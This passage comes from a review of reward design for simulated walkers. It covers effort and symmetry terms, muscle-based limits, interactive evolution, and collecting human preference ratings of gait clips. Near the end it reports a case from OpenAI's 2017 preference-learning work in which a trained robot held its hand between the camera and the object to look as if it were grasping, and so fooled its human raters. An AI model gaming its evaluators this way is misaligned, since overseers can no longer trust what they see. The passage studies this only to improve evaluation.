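Yu and colleagues kept the high weight and made the early steps easier. Simulated forces steadied the pelvis against swaying sideways and pushed it towards the target speed. The training program weakened these forces in stages until they were gone, moving on only when the body kept its balance and earned at least 70% of the score it had earned with full assistance. They had earlier tried a different form of help, putting a wall on each side of the body and gradually moving the walls apart. This failed because the body learned to lean on a wall, leaned further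 as the gap grew, and eventually fell.

The weight itself can also change during training. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained bodies with up to 90 simulated muscles. A heavy effort penalty from the start made learning collapse, so they started at zero and let the program adjust the weight:

1. After each trial, it updates a running average of the score for walking speed alone.
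2. If the average has stayed above a threshold for some time, it raises the effort weight by a small step.
3. If the average falls below the threshold, it lowers the weight by the same step.
4. If the average has only just recovered, it shrinks the step, so that the weight rises more slowly next time.

The weight rose quickly for simple bodies, but for complex ones the walking collapsed many times before the increases became small enough. The same rule produced a different schedule for each body without anyone having to set it by hand.

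Kim and Lee (2024), in *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards*, changed the measure of energy instead. They estimated the metabolic energy of a humanoid with 120 muscles, counting both heat and mechanical work. Their reward first used the rate of energy use at each step, then switched to the cost of transport, or energy per distance traveled, over the whole trial. A body at rest has a low rate of energy use, but its cost of transport has no upper limit because it covers no distance. The humanoid took four or five steps when trained with the rate alone, and fell without learning to move forward when trained with the cost of transport alone. Switching from the first to the second produced stable walking. Without any energy reward, the humanoid fell immediately, which suggests that for a body with so many muscles, an energy term can guide the early search as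 well as hold it back.

### Left and right

A term for symmetry addresses limping and dragging more directly. The natural way to measure it is to compare the two legs over a full stride, but that gives the training algorithm no information until the stride ends, and an untrained controller doesn't have regular strides. Yu and colleagues therefore compared the controller's reactions. If it bends the left knee in some pose, it should bend the right knee by the same amount in the mirror image of that pose. The penalty adds up the differences over all the states $s_i$ in a batch of training:

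$$L_{\text{sym}} = \sum_i \bigl\lVert \pi(s_i) - M_a\bigl(\pi(M_s(s_i))\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the controller, $M_s$ swaps left and right in what the body senses, and $M_a$ swaps them in the torques. To measure the result they used the index $2\lvert X_L - X_R\rvert/(X_L + X_R)$, where $X_L$ and $X_R$ are the average torques of the two legs. It is 0 when the legs work equally hard.

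| Two-legged body | Average torque | Asymmetry index |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, with helper and symmetry term | 2.01 | 0.015 |
| Walking, with helper only | 2.98 | 0.113 |
| Walking, neither, energy weight cut to 0.1 | 5.96 | 0.042 |
| Running, with helper and symmetry term | 5.57 | 0.003 |
| Running, with helper only | 6.05 | 0.498 |

An index of 0.498 means that one leg produced about two thirds more torque than the other, and the symmetry term almost eliminated this difference. The jerky walker in the third row was more symmetric than the smoother one above it, so a gait can be symmetric and still look bad.

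The symmetry term also doesn't rule out a one-legged hop. A controller that keeps hopping on whichever leg it starts on responds to mirrored poses with mirrored actions, so it incurs no penalty. Neither does one that jumps with both feet together. In *Generative GaitNet*, Park, Min and colleagues (2022) built mirroring into the controller itself by learning half of the gait cycle and reflecting it for the other half, but they point out that such a controller can still walk asymmetrically. This freedom is sometimes useful, as when Yu and colleagues put a 10-kilogram load in their humanoid's right hand and it moved its left side more vigorously to compensate, as a person might.

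Yu and colleagues' simulated bodies changed gait with speed, as Fu and colleagues' robot did. The two-legged body walked at 1 metre per second and ran at 5. The four-legged body trotted at 2 metres per second and either trotted or galloped at 7, depending on the random starting point. The humanoid swung its arms when it ran but kept them almost still when it walked. Yu and colleagues concede that the movement is not as good as animation that uses recordings of real motion.

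### Limits borrowed from muscle

Most simulated joints can produce the same maximum torque in any position. Human joints can't, because a muscle's force depends on its length and how fast it is shortening. Many muscles also cross two joints, so the strength of the ankle depends partly on the angle of the knee. A search can therefore find gaits that rely on strength in poses where a real person would have little.

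*Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* (Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a jump. With constant torque limits, a two-dimensional simulated figure bent its knees and ankles extremely far for a longer push and jumped to 1.6 metres. A figure with simulated muscles reached 1.27 metres. In one of the deeply bent poses, the knee produced 163 newton-metres of torque, compared with about 102 in the nearest combination of joint torques that muscles could deliver.

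Simulating all the muscles is slow. It took 7.5 minutes per round of training, against 30 seconds with plain joint torques. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained two small neural networks on data from a muscle model. One takes a torque that muscles couldn't produce in the current pose and corrects it to the nearest possible one. The other estimates the effort that a torque requires,

$$E(\theta,\dot\theta,\tau) = \min_{0 \le a \le 1} \sum_j w_j\,a_j,$$

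where $a_j$ is the activation of muscle $j$, from 0 for relaxed to 1 for fully active, $w_j$ grows with the muscle's strength, and the minimum covers all activations that produce the torque $\tau$. With the corrected limits, the figure jumped to 1.26 metres in a way that looked like the muscle model's jump.

The same networks improved walking. With constant torque limits, the humanoid twisted from side to side and moved its ankles unnaturally fast. The muscle-like limits restricted it to torques a person could produce, and the effort estimate gave it longer, slower strides with less twisting. In the running task, the version with constant limits always hopped at a high frequency, while the muscle-like versions ran. But the gait at walking speed still depended on the energy weight. With a low weight, even the muscle-like humanoid hopped, and with too high a weight, no version learned to walk.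 Jiang and colleagues call that hop natural-looking. It was within human ability, and at that weight nothing in the objective favoured walking over hopping.

### The knee that stays too straight

When a person's foot lands, the knee bends by about 20 degrees and the large muscles at the front of the thigh keep it from collapsing. A straight leg would let the bones carry the load and spare those muscles. Minimising effort therefore tends to remove the bend and produce a stiff-legged walk.

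Ackermann and van den Bogert (2010), in *Optimality Principles for Model-Based Prediction of Human Gait*, tested how far this depends on the definition of effort. They used a flat model with eight muscle groups in each leg and searched for the best repeating stride at 1.1 metres per second. The quantity to minimise was

$$J = \frac{1}{\sum_i \omega_i}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \omega_i \int_0^T a_i(t)^p\,dt,$$

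where $T$ is the duration of the gait cycle, $a_i$ the activation of muscle group $i$, and $\omega_i$ its weight. They either weighted all muscles equally or weighted each by its volume, and they tried four values of the exponent $p$. With $p = 1$, a muscle at half activation costs twice as much as one at quarter activation. With $p = 10$ it costs about a thousand times as much, so the search spreads the work to keep any one muscle from working hard. The table gives the largest knee bend while the foot was on the ground.

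| Weighting of muscles | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = 3$ | $p = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1° | 42° | 33° | 26° |
| By volume | 1° | 1° | 4° | 20° |

All eight versions are reasonable ways to write "use as little effort as possible", yet their predictions range from a rigid leg to a deep crouch. Ackermann and van den Bogert describe the versions that gave straight legs as closer to energy use and the others as closer to fatigue, a division they admit is imperfect. They conclude that avoiding fatigue may be one of the main principles of human walking. *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking* (McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues, 2022) supports the division with evidence from real walkers, who used more energy overall to spare individual muscles.

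Jiang and colleagues' humanoid had the same fault, even though it was running. It didn't produce the large torque that people use to straighten the knee early in the stride. Jiang and colleagues cite a different explanation, from biomechanics, that a gait with almost no joint torque is unstable and people may bend their knees to be ready for surprises. A simulator with a perfectly predictable floor doesn't reward being ready for them.

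Schumacher and colleagues met an extreme form of the problem. Their controllers saved muscle effort by pushing the knee backwards past its normal range, so that the joint's own stop held the leg straight. To prevent this they added a cost for "pain", which stands for loads that could injure a person. In the later journal version, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (2025), the full reward is

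$$r = r_{\text{vel}} - c_{\text{effort}} - c_{\text{pain}},$$

$$c_{\text{effort}} = \alpha(t)\sum_m a_m^3 + \frac{w_1}{M}\sum_m (u_m - u_m^{\text{prev}})^2 + w_2\,N_{\text{active}},$$

$$c_{\text{pain}} = w_3 \sum_i \tau_i^{\text{lim}} + w_4 \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{F}{W} - 1.2\right).$$

Here $r_{\text{vel}}$ rewards reaching 1.2 metres per second, and $\alpha(t)$ is the adaptive weight. $M$ is the number of muscles, $u_m$ is the signal to muscle $m$, and $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of muscles with activation above 0.15. The pain cost grows with the torque $\tau_i^{\text{lim}}$ with which a joint presses against its stop, and with any force $F$ on the feet above 1.2 times body weight $W$.

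The researchers measured the share of the gait cycle in which joint angles stayed within one standard deviation of human recordings. The share was 67% for a two-dimensional body with 18 muscles and 73% for a three-dimensional one with 22, but only 50% and 43% for bodies with 90 and 80 muscles. The test is strict, since a natural gait with slightly shifted angles would score low, but these figures come from the most human-like controller found in ten training runs. The 90-muscle body still bent its knees too little.

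Schumacher and colleagues also tried a fixed effort weight, metabolic energy and the cost of transport. Some of these gave low muscle activity, but the movement was further from the human data. They had wanted the energy argument to work, but they suspect that saving energy is not enough of an incentive for a human-like gait when the learning method is so flexible.

### Gait terms written by hand

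Engineers who need a robot to walk often skip the general principle and reward the feature they want. Foot air time, one of the gait terms in the Berkeley Humanoid's objective, is a common example. One usual form is

$$r_{\text{air}} = \sum_f (t_f - t_{\min})\,\mathbb{1}[\text{foot } f \text{ has just landed}],$$

where $t_f$ is the time the foot has spent in the air, and $t_{\min}$ might be half a second. A step of 0.3 seconds then loses 0.2 points, and one of 0.7 seconds gains 0.2, so small hurried steps cost points. A foot that never lands neither gains nor loses anything, and a long jump with both feet earns the reward twice. The term lengthens steps without ensuring that the feet take turns.

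Designers therefore add terms to the objective. In *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025) wanted to avoid the "overly crouched" posture that training often gives to humanoids. When walking, their controller for the Unitree G1 earns rewards for placing its feet in time with a gait clock, lifting them clear of the ground and keeping the supporting knee straight. When running, it earns rewards for a strong push-off, short ground contact and phases with both feet in the air. The program applies each group of rewards only to its own gait, which avoids conflicts like the one in the *Eureka* session, where a penalty for having both feet in the air may have spoiled a run.

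Another of their terms gives the arms a job:

$$r_{\text{arms}} = -L_z^2 - 0.4\,(L_{\text{left},z} - L_{\text{right},z})^2,$$

where $L_z$ is the angular momentum of the whole body about the vertical axis, and the other two symbols are the shares of the left and right arms. Swinging legs twist the body, and the first part rewards the arms for cancelling the twist. When one arm swings forward and the other back, they turn the body the same way, so their shares are equal and the second part is zero. When both swing forward together, the shares have opposite signs and the controller loses points. In simulation the arms and legs did largely cancel each other. The real robot stood, walked and came to a halt with coordinated arms, while running remained in simulation.

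These terms work because someone already knows what the gait should look like, and their details can be wrong. Peng and colleagues reward a straight supporting knee to correct crouching, but the muscle models needed that knee to bend more. Schumacher and colleagues tried a step clock, preset joint angles and a penalty for twisting the torso. All of them helped produce stable gaits, but they interfered with saving effort and didn't lead to natural movement. Nobody has a ready list of such terms for a creature made of blocks.

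### What the added terms don't settle

The same reward can produce different gaits in different models of the same body. Schumacher and colleagues' 80-muscle body, simulated in MuJoCo, swayed its torso from side to side, while their 90-muscle body in a more detailed simulator swayed much less. The two models differ in muscle layout, foot shape and tendons, which are rigid in MuJoCo and elastic in the other simulator, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the swaying. Defenders of the physical approach can reasonably answer that the model needs improving, but they could say this of any failure, which makes their claim that correct physics is enough hard to test. That claim also applies only to bodies that resemble animals, since the gait that saves a robot the most energy may not look like a person's.

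The starting posture can also decide the gait. Kim and Lee's humanoid learned to jump with both feet when each trial began with both feet on the ground, and to walk when each trial began with the left or right leg lifted at random. They suggest that a humanoid standing on both feet is more likely to find a two-footed jump by chance than a step. Even the version that walked didn't swing its arms, and it landed on the front of the foot. Ackermann and van den Bogert used a different method, but in four of the seven versions they ran from two starting guesses, the two guesses led to clearly different strides. One of those guesses came from a simulation fitted to recordings of people.

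Researchers also rely on human judgement when they choose the weights. Yu and colleagues set the strength of each joint by how strong it seemed, and found that a humanoid with much stronger legs hopped. Schumacher and colleagues used no human data during training, but they chose the fixed weights by comparing the resulting gaits with recordings. Predictive simulations of human walking often require several weights. The cost in *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models*, for instance, combines metabolic energy, muscle activity, joint acceleration, the passive resistance of the joints and arm effort, each with its own weight.

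In *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations*, the researchers chose both the terms and the weights by trial and error, according to how realistic the simulated walk was at 1.3 metres per second. They warn of a considerable risk of overfitting, because walking at one speed probably contains too little information to identify what people minimise, and several different sets of weights may fit it equally well. They recommend fitting the weights to many walking conditions instead.

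## Letting a person choose which gaits breed

Researchers who adjust the weights in an objective until the walk looks right are already judging gaits by eye, but they have to express each judgement as a number in a formula. In interactive evolution, a person picks which figures breed without having to specify what makes a gait good.

### Ventrella's funny figures

In 1994, Jeffrey Ventrella evolved stick figures using formulas for speed and posture. *Disney Meets Darwin* (Ventrella, 1995) also let an animator reward similar figures that moved amusingly. Richard Dawkins in 1986 and Sims in 1991, among others, had already bred still images by hand, but Ventrella had people judge motion as it happened.

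The figures move in a simple world with gravity, momentum and friction. A motor swings each joint back and forth in a sine wave, which can be written as

$$\theta_j(t) = \bar\theta_j + A_j \sin(\omega t + \varphi_j),$$

where $\bar\theta_j$ is the joint's resting angle, $A_j$ the size of the swing, $\omega$ its pace and $\varphi_j$ its timing relative to the other joints. The genes determine the anatomy as well as the swings, so breeding changes both. The animator works in a loop:

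1. The program displays a population of figures, all moving.
2. The animator selects some of them and gives rewards or penalties.
3. The program breeds the next population from one parent or two.
4. The new population appears on screen, and the animator chooses again.

The animator can also let the population evolve automatically. Ventrella gave this mode five adjustable criteria, which reward locomotion and holding the head high, and penalize hitting the head on the ground, moving the head too much and flipping the body over.

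About a hundred generations of selection by automatic criteria produced a few figures that resembled real animals and many more that were surreal. One population, evolved for locomotion and head height, became a family of what Ventrella calls snakes ambling on crutches. They met the objective, which required only that they travel and keep their heads up.

The two modes complement each other. Many figures in the first generations only tremble or writhe on the ground, so an animator looking for a good walk has little to choose from. The automatic criteria can get a population moving, and the animator can then favour the figures with some style. Ventrella describes the population as adapting to both the animator's evaluations and the fitness settings.

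Ventrella wanted expressive and funny movement, not realism, and was happy to break the laws of physics as cartoons do. He remarks that a walk with an affected style may use more energy than an automatically evolved one and still be funnier. A heavy penalty on energy would tend to remove such a walk. His work shows how a person can steer evolution towards a quality that has no formula, but not that the result looks natural. The evidence for humour is informal. He reports that the animator's choices made the figures funnier and that observers whimpered in pity as the figures writhed, but he did not have viewers compare figures bred with and without an animator.

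"One cannot evolve anything one wants", he writes, because the genes can describe only a finite range of bodies and movements. The motors also repeat a fixed pattern of swings from birth, so a figure cannot react to its surroundings. However many generations a person spent choosing, they could not breed a figure that catches itself after a stumble.

### What the choosing costs

A person can judge a picture at a glance, but a gait takes at least a few strides. Suppose each population has twenty candidates, each clip lasts five seconds, and the search runs for 50 generations. The person watches for

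$$20 \times 50 \times 5\ \text{s} = 5{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 83\ \text{minutes},$$

and the search gets only 1,000 evaluations. The table compares this with the automatic searches of Reil and Husbands and of Sims, assuming that someone had to watch every candidate for the same five seconds.

| Search | Evaluations | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 20 candidates, 50 generations | 1,000 | 83 minutes |
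| Reil and Husbands, one run | 6,000 | 8 hours |
| Sims, one run of 100 generations | up to 30,000 | 42 hours |
| Reil and Husbands, per walker that stayed up | 60,000 | 83 hours |

The last row is so high because only one run in ten produced a walker that lasted the full trial. If a person can judge four walkers at once, showing them together cuts the time from 83 minutes to about 21, but the search still has only 1,000 evaluations.

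Few people would complete a long series of evaluations. In *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, Woolley and Stanley (2014) cite a survey by Hideyuki Takagi reporting that a typical session of interactive evolution lasts only 10 to 20 generations, or 200 to 400 evaluations with twenty candidates per generation. In *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010) found that users of their animation tool began to quit after roughly 20 rounds if they saw no significant improvement.

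People also judge worse as they tire. *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012) describes this fatigue as a large drop in the quality and accuracy of answers under repeated questioning. A tired rater who keeps going may therefore mislead the search, which is arguably worse than stopping.

Designers usually respond with small populations and high mutation rates, so that each generation brings visible change. But a large random change to a controller that balances will often make the walker fall. Another approach is to pass the work from one person to the next. On Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, chains of users evolved a recognisable skull in 74 generations and a car in 106, far more than one person's session would allow. Woolley and Stanley instead let a single user start an automatic search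 for unusual variants of whatever the user had selected. In a maze task for simulated robots, this combination found solutions three to four times faster than the automatic search alone.

### Starting from a walk that already works

Much of a rater's effort goes into candidates that can't walk at all. Lim and Thalmann (1999), in *Pro-actively Interactive Evolution for Computer Animation*, avoided these by starting from a finished walk for a humanoid with 47 joint angles. Their genes are the curves of those angles over time, and a mutation adds a smooth random curve to some of them:

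$$\theta_j^{\text{new}}(t) = \theta_j(t) + d_j(t).$$

Because each gene corresponds to one visible joint, the user can control the variation as well as the selection. Clicking the left elbow, for instance, switches its mutations on or off. The user can also fix a pose at a chosen moment, and every later variant has to pass through it. Ventrella's users, by contrast, could breed from a figure with good legs and bad arms, but the next generation might well have worse legs.

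*Solve Customers' Problems* (Lim and Thalmann, 2000) describes a second version, which evolved only a scale and an offset for each joint in a walking model built from biomechanical data. The screen showed five walks at a time, and the user picked one to mutate or two to mate. Each style took a few minutes to evolve, which is the only measurement in either paper. Lim and Thalmann did not time anyone setting the same parameters by hand or ask viewers about the results.

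Both versions edit joint angles without simulating forces, so a variant can slide its feet or lean so far that a real body would topple. Someone also has to supply the first walk, which is hard for a body that nobody can record. *Interactive Evolutionary Design of Motion Variants*, which also starts from an existing motion, adds a filter that screens the variants by measures the user has set.

### Choosing which clips to show

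Ordinary interactive evolution uses each answer from a person only once, to pick parents. Brochu and colleagues kept every answer and used them all to decide what to show next. They worked on animated smoke, whose look depends on up to twelve numerical settings, but the same problem arises with any movement that has a few adjustable parameters.

They assume that the user has a hidden score $f$ for every combination of settings, and that each judgement adds some random error of size $\sigma$. The chance that the user prefers clip $r$ to clip $c$ is then

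$$P(r \succ c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(r) - f(c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two equally good clips give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as $r$ pulls ahead. From the answers so far the program estimates $f$ everywhere, along with its own uncertainty. It then picks clips with a good chance of beating the current best, either because their estimated score is high or because it knows little about that region. This is Bayesian optimisation.

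To measure the effort, Brochu and colleagues showed users a target animation and had them search for it with four settings free to vary. They defined the error as the distance between the settings the user accepted and the target's settings.

| What the user did in each round | Rounds | Clips viewed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two clips, program tuned by an expert | 12.4 | 22.7 | 0.44 |
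| Chose between two clips, program tuned on earlier sessions | 8.5 | 14.4 | 0.36 |
| Compared four clips, program tuned on earlier sessions | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.22 |
| Scored one clip from 0 to 1 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.31 |

Pairs needed the fewest clips, and sets of four gave the closest match. Scoring single clips took the most viewing. Brochu and colleagues had expected this because people's scales drift over time and early examples influence later scores. They also conclude that scoring was less accurate, but their figures support this only in comparison with sets of four. The average error with pairs was slightly higher than with scores and varied a great deal between sessions.

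A further experiment used earlier sessions to predict which kinds of smoke people tend to want. With these predictions, users who had an animation in mind needed an average of 6.5 rounds instead of 11.25, and rated the result closer to what they had imagined (7.4 out of 10, against 6.6). All 15 sessions without the predictions came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement if the same people took part in both sets of sessions.

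Fifty answers from a person can be enough to learn which values they prefer for four settings, or perhaps twelve. A neural network controller has far more weights than that, and most combinations of them make the walker fall.

### Letting a model answer for the person

Hornby and Bongard went further and automated most of the choices. Their system trains a small neural network on the person's choices and uses it as the objective for ordinary automatic evolution. After 25 generations, it shows the person a new set of candidates. The person sees fifteen designs at a time, but the hidden population has 75, so the network scores nearly 1,900 designs between rounds.

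They tested this on a drawing task, in which the goal was to arrange four connected lines into a square. A program stood in for the user and chose the drawings closest to a square. They ran each method 250 times.

| Objective between questions | Runs reaching 99% of a perfect square | Average rounds in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| None, the user's picks breed directly | 2.8% | 69 |
| Network that predicts a score | 45.6% | 46 |
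| Network that predicts which of two is better | 83.6% | 25 |

The last method may have done best partly because it derives extra comparisons from the user's answers. If the user prefers A to B and B to C, the program infers a preference for A over C and trains on that too. But the simulated user, unlike a person, never tired or contradicted itself. A single wrong answer from a person would affect every comparison derived from it.

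Bongard and Hornby (2013), in *Combining fitness-based search and user modeling in evolutionary robotics*, applied the idea to a four-legged robot that had to get round a wall to reach a target. The fitness function rewarded closeness to the target, so plain evolution tended to produce robots that walked up to the wall and stopped. Going round the wall lowers the score at first because the robot has to move away from the target, just as changing a hop into a walk means stumbling first. A person can see the route at once. Search that used both fitness and a model of the user solved the task in less time than search that used either alone.

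*Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems* (Hornby and Bongard, 2015), their project's final report, gives an example closer to natural movement. A robot that was supposed to swing along underneath a row of rungs sometimes swung up between them and walked across the top. A user can keep preferring robots that stay below, even ones that fall off sooner, until evolution mainly improves the swing.

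The report also describes a follow-up with the wall, in which the objective was

$$f = f_u \times \sigma.$$

Here $f_u$ is the ordinary fitness and $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, is how much the model predicts the user would like the robot's behaviour. Simulated users again stood in for people, each giving one preference a minute for half an hour. A robot got past the wall in 53 of 300 runs with one user who favoured going round the right side, and in 86 with two users who agreed. Only 25 runs succeeded with two users who favoured opposite sides, fewer than with a single user, partly because training separate models for them took computing time away from evolution.

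None of these robots had to walk gracefully, and the model could not have detected whether they did. It received six sensor readings from each robot, all taken at once, halfway through the trial. Those readings are enough to distinguish left from right, but a limping robot and one with an even gait could produce the same six numbers.

The single-user runs averaged about 3,100 generations of 30 controllers, or up to 94,000 candidates, while the user gave around 30 answers. Watching every candidate for five seconds would have taken up to 130 hours. The gap is wider in reinforcement learning, where watching one six-second trial from each of Rudin and colleagues' 4,096 simulated robots would take nearly seven hours, several times longer than the whole training run. A search on that scale can use human judgement only if a model predicts what people would say about gaits they never see. To judge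 naturalness, the model needs data on the movement itself over at least a stride or two.

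## Collecting ratings: what raters see and what they are asked

A model that rates clips in place of a person learns only from that person's answers. If a fault isn't visible in the clips, or the question doesn't cover it, the model can't learn to penalize it. Anyone collecting ratings therefore has to choose the form of the answers, the length of the clips, the wording of the question and what the rater sees on the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives these details for a system that used human comparisons to train simulated bodies, including Hopper, Walker, Half Cheetah and Ant.

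### Scores or comparisons

A rater can score each clip, for instance from 0 to 4, or pick the better of two. Brochu and colleagues pointed out that scores can drift. Early in training, when most bodies collapse immediately, a rater may give 3 to a stumble that would earn 1 a few hours later. A comparison between that stumble and a collapse stays true, because the stumble is still better.

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the simulated robots, though they give no figures. They also tested how well a model learns from each kind of answer, and comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Human inconsistency can't explain that difference, because a program supplied the answers in this test and its scores were perfectly accurate. Christiano and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards,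 which vary so much in size that a model has trouble predicting them. In video games, where they used little more than the sign of each reward, neither comparisons nor scores worked consistently better.

A comparison doesn't show whether either clip is good, since a rater would still pick one if both showed a body falling over. Asking raters to also rate each clip on its own fills this gap. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), participants wearing exoskeletons (motorised frames) rated whether each setting was acceptable for continued walking and also compared settings directly. If someone preferred the setting they had rated lower, they answered both questions again until the answers agreed. This removes slips, but it may also teach people to make their answers match.

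### How long a clip should last

The robot clips in the 2017 study lasted 1.5 seconds, and the contractors rating them typically answered in three to five seconds. At four seconds per answer, one person gives 900 answers an hour. Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length by timing the raters. People needed a while just to work out what very short clips showed, but for longer clips the answering time rose in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips gave the model more information per clip but less per frame, and single frames worked much worse than clips.

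Those raters were judging progress and height, which are visible almost at once, but naturalness probably takes longer to judge. *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models* (Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin, 1998, reposted in 2023) cites an experiment in which viewers saw only points of light on a walker's joints. Viewers needed 1.6 to 2.7 seconds, or about two step cycles, to recognise the walker's sex. A limp is a difference between one leg's steps and the other's, so a viewer has to see each leg step at least once and preferably twice. At two steps per second, a 1.5-second clip shows only three steps. Clips of three or four seconds would be safer for judging a gait, though raters would give fewer answers per hour.

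*Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on generating gestures for speaking characters and found that most rating studies used much longer clips, of 8 to 15 seconds. Clips that long have a drawback for training a walker, because if the body walks well for six seconds and then trips, the rater has to weigh the two parts against each other, and the answer doesn't show which part decided it.

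### Ties, careless raters and agreement

The 2017 contractors could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which trains the model to score the two about equally. They left "can't tell" answers out of the data. Without these options, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess is recorded as a real preference. Some raters may use "can't tell" to avoid thinking, and the instructions for the video games reserved it for true confusion.

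Paid raters sometimes click without looking. Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, dealt with this when they collected ratings of human figures animated from written descriptions. They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them batches of 20 clips. Five clips in each batch were hidden tests for which the researchers had already chosen the right ratings, leaving out clips on which opinions could reasonably differ. They rejected a batch if more than two of the five test ratings were more than one point off. Raters also had to watch every video to the end and spend at least 12 seconds on it.

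On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater who always clicks 2 is never more than one point away from a right answer of 1, 2 or 3, so only test clips that are plainly very good or very bad will catch such a rater. When raters compare pairs of clips instead, a guesser gets half the test pairs right on average. A test of ten pairs with one mistake allowed would pass about 1% of guessers and about 91% of raters who answer correctly 95% of the time.

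Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between people who rated the same clip, and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect if the ratings had landed on the clips at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Suppose two raters choose the same clip in 80% of pairs, and left and right win equally often. They disagree on 20% of pairs where chance would produce 50%, so alpha is about 0.6. Voas and colleagues report 0.647 for naturalness and 0.701 for how well the movement matched its description.

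One study collected three ratings for every clip and averaged them. Repetition makes an answer more reliable. If each rater picks the generally preferred clip 80% of the time, the majority of three raters does so 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. But 900 answers can cover either 900 pairs once or 300 pairs three times. Covering more pairs gives the model more gaits to learn from, and errors on similar clips partly cancel out. A reasonable compromise is to repeat only enough pairs to calculate alpha, a measure of agreement between raters.

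Low agreement can come from careless raters, a vague question or real differences in taste. Dietzel and Martin (2024), in *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence*, warn that survey results vary with the people surveyed. They asked five dancers and choreographers and seven engineers to judge how well a robot arm reproduced a dancer's movements. People who build robots may not judge the naturalness of a gait as the general public would. Nagy and colleagues found that gesture studies seldom report who their raters were and don't use attention checks consistently.

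### What the question asks for

Raters can agree closely without judging naturalness. The 2017 instructions for the Walker told contractors to prefer the clip in which the body's centre moved to the right and, if the clips were roughly tied on that, the one in which the centre was higher. The instructions never mentioned naturalness. A contractor who followed them exactly would choose a fast one-legged hop over a slower even walk. If the speeds were about equal, the contractor might still choose the hop because its centre bounced higher.

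Christiano and colleagues deliberately asked raters about much the same things as the usual score measures, because they wanted to know whether comparisons could replace that score for these simulated bodies. For the Ant, they told raters to look first for an upright body, and the human answers trained it better than answers computed from the usual score. In another experiment, they wanted the Half Cheetah to move forward on one leg and taught it to do so with 800 comparisons, which shows that human ratings can produce a one-legged gait as well as remove one.

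For a natural walk, the instruction might read:

> Both clips show the same simulated body, which is supposed to walk forwards. Choose the clip in which it walks more naturally, meaning the way you would expect a body of this shape to walk. A slower walk can be more natural, but a body that stands still or falls is worse than one that walks. Consider the whole body, and judge only what happens in the clip. Click "tie" if the two walks look equally natural, even if they differ. Click "can't tell" if you cannot see the movement well enough to judge.

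The phrase "a body of this shape" keeps raters from marking the Walker down for having no arms or head. In gesture studies, Nagy and colleagues found questions such as "Does the motion resemble a real human?" and "Which motion is most believable?" The first would not suit a creature made of blocks.

The instruction names the task because a motionless body makes no unnatural movements, so raters might otherwise prefer it. It mentions slower walks because raters easily mistake speed for quality, and a computer can measure speed without their help.

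The draft deliberately lists no faults. A sentence such as "both legs should take turns" would help an inexperienced rater notice a hop. But raters might treat the list as complete and accept a walker that alternates its legs while flailing its arms, in which case the list would be one more proxy. Nobody has tested this wording, so a designer should first try it on a few people, using pairs that have a clear answer, such as an even walk and a faster hop. If they choose the hop, the wording needs more work.

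When raters answer several questions about the same clip, a good impression on one point can raise their ratings on another. Nagy and colleagues describe a 2020 contest in which raters judged how well gestures suited the speech. Recorded human gestures paired with the wrong speech scored higher than the gestures of every competing program. The organisers have always shown clips without sound when they ask about human-likeness, and in later contests they changed how they test the match with speech. With walkers, raters could judge a body more natural because it gets further. Asking only about naturalness reduces that risk.

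### What raters cannot see

Christiano and colleagues removed the usual torque penalty from their robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque. With both feet on the floor, for instance, a walker's legs can push hard against each other without visibly moving. A designer who cares about effort therefore has to measure it and keep a penalty for it alongside the ratings.

The camera angle can also mislead raters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Training favoured whatever looked like a grasp from the camera's position, so the robot held its hand in front of the object instead. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

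Raters could also favour a gait because the camera angle hides its flaws. In an exact side view, the near leg covers the far one, and if both are the same colour, a rater may not notice that one only trails. Colouring the legs differently helps. For a body that moves in three dimensions, a side view also hides swaying and the distance between the feet, while a front view hides stride length. Raters are more likely to notice such flaws if they see both views at once or if the angle changes from pair to pair.

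A checked floor lets raters see foot sliding. If the camera travels with the body over a plain floor, a planted foot and a sliding foot both move backwards across the picture, and raters can hardly tell them apart. Shadows help show whether a foot touches the ground or hovers just above it.

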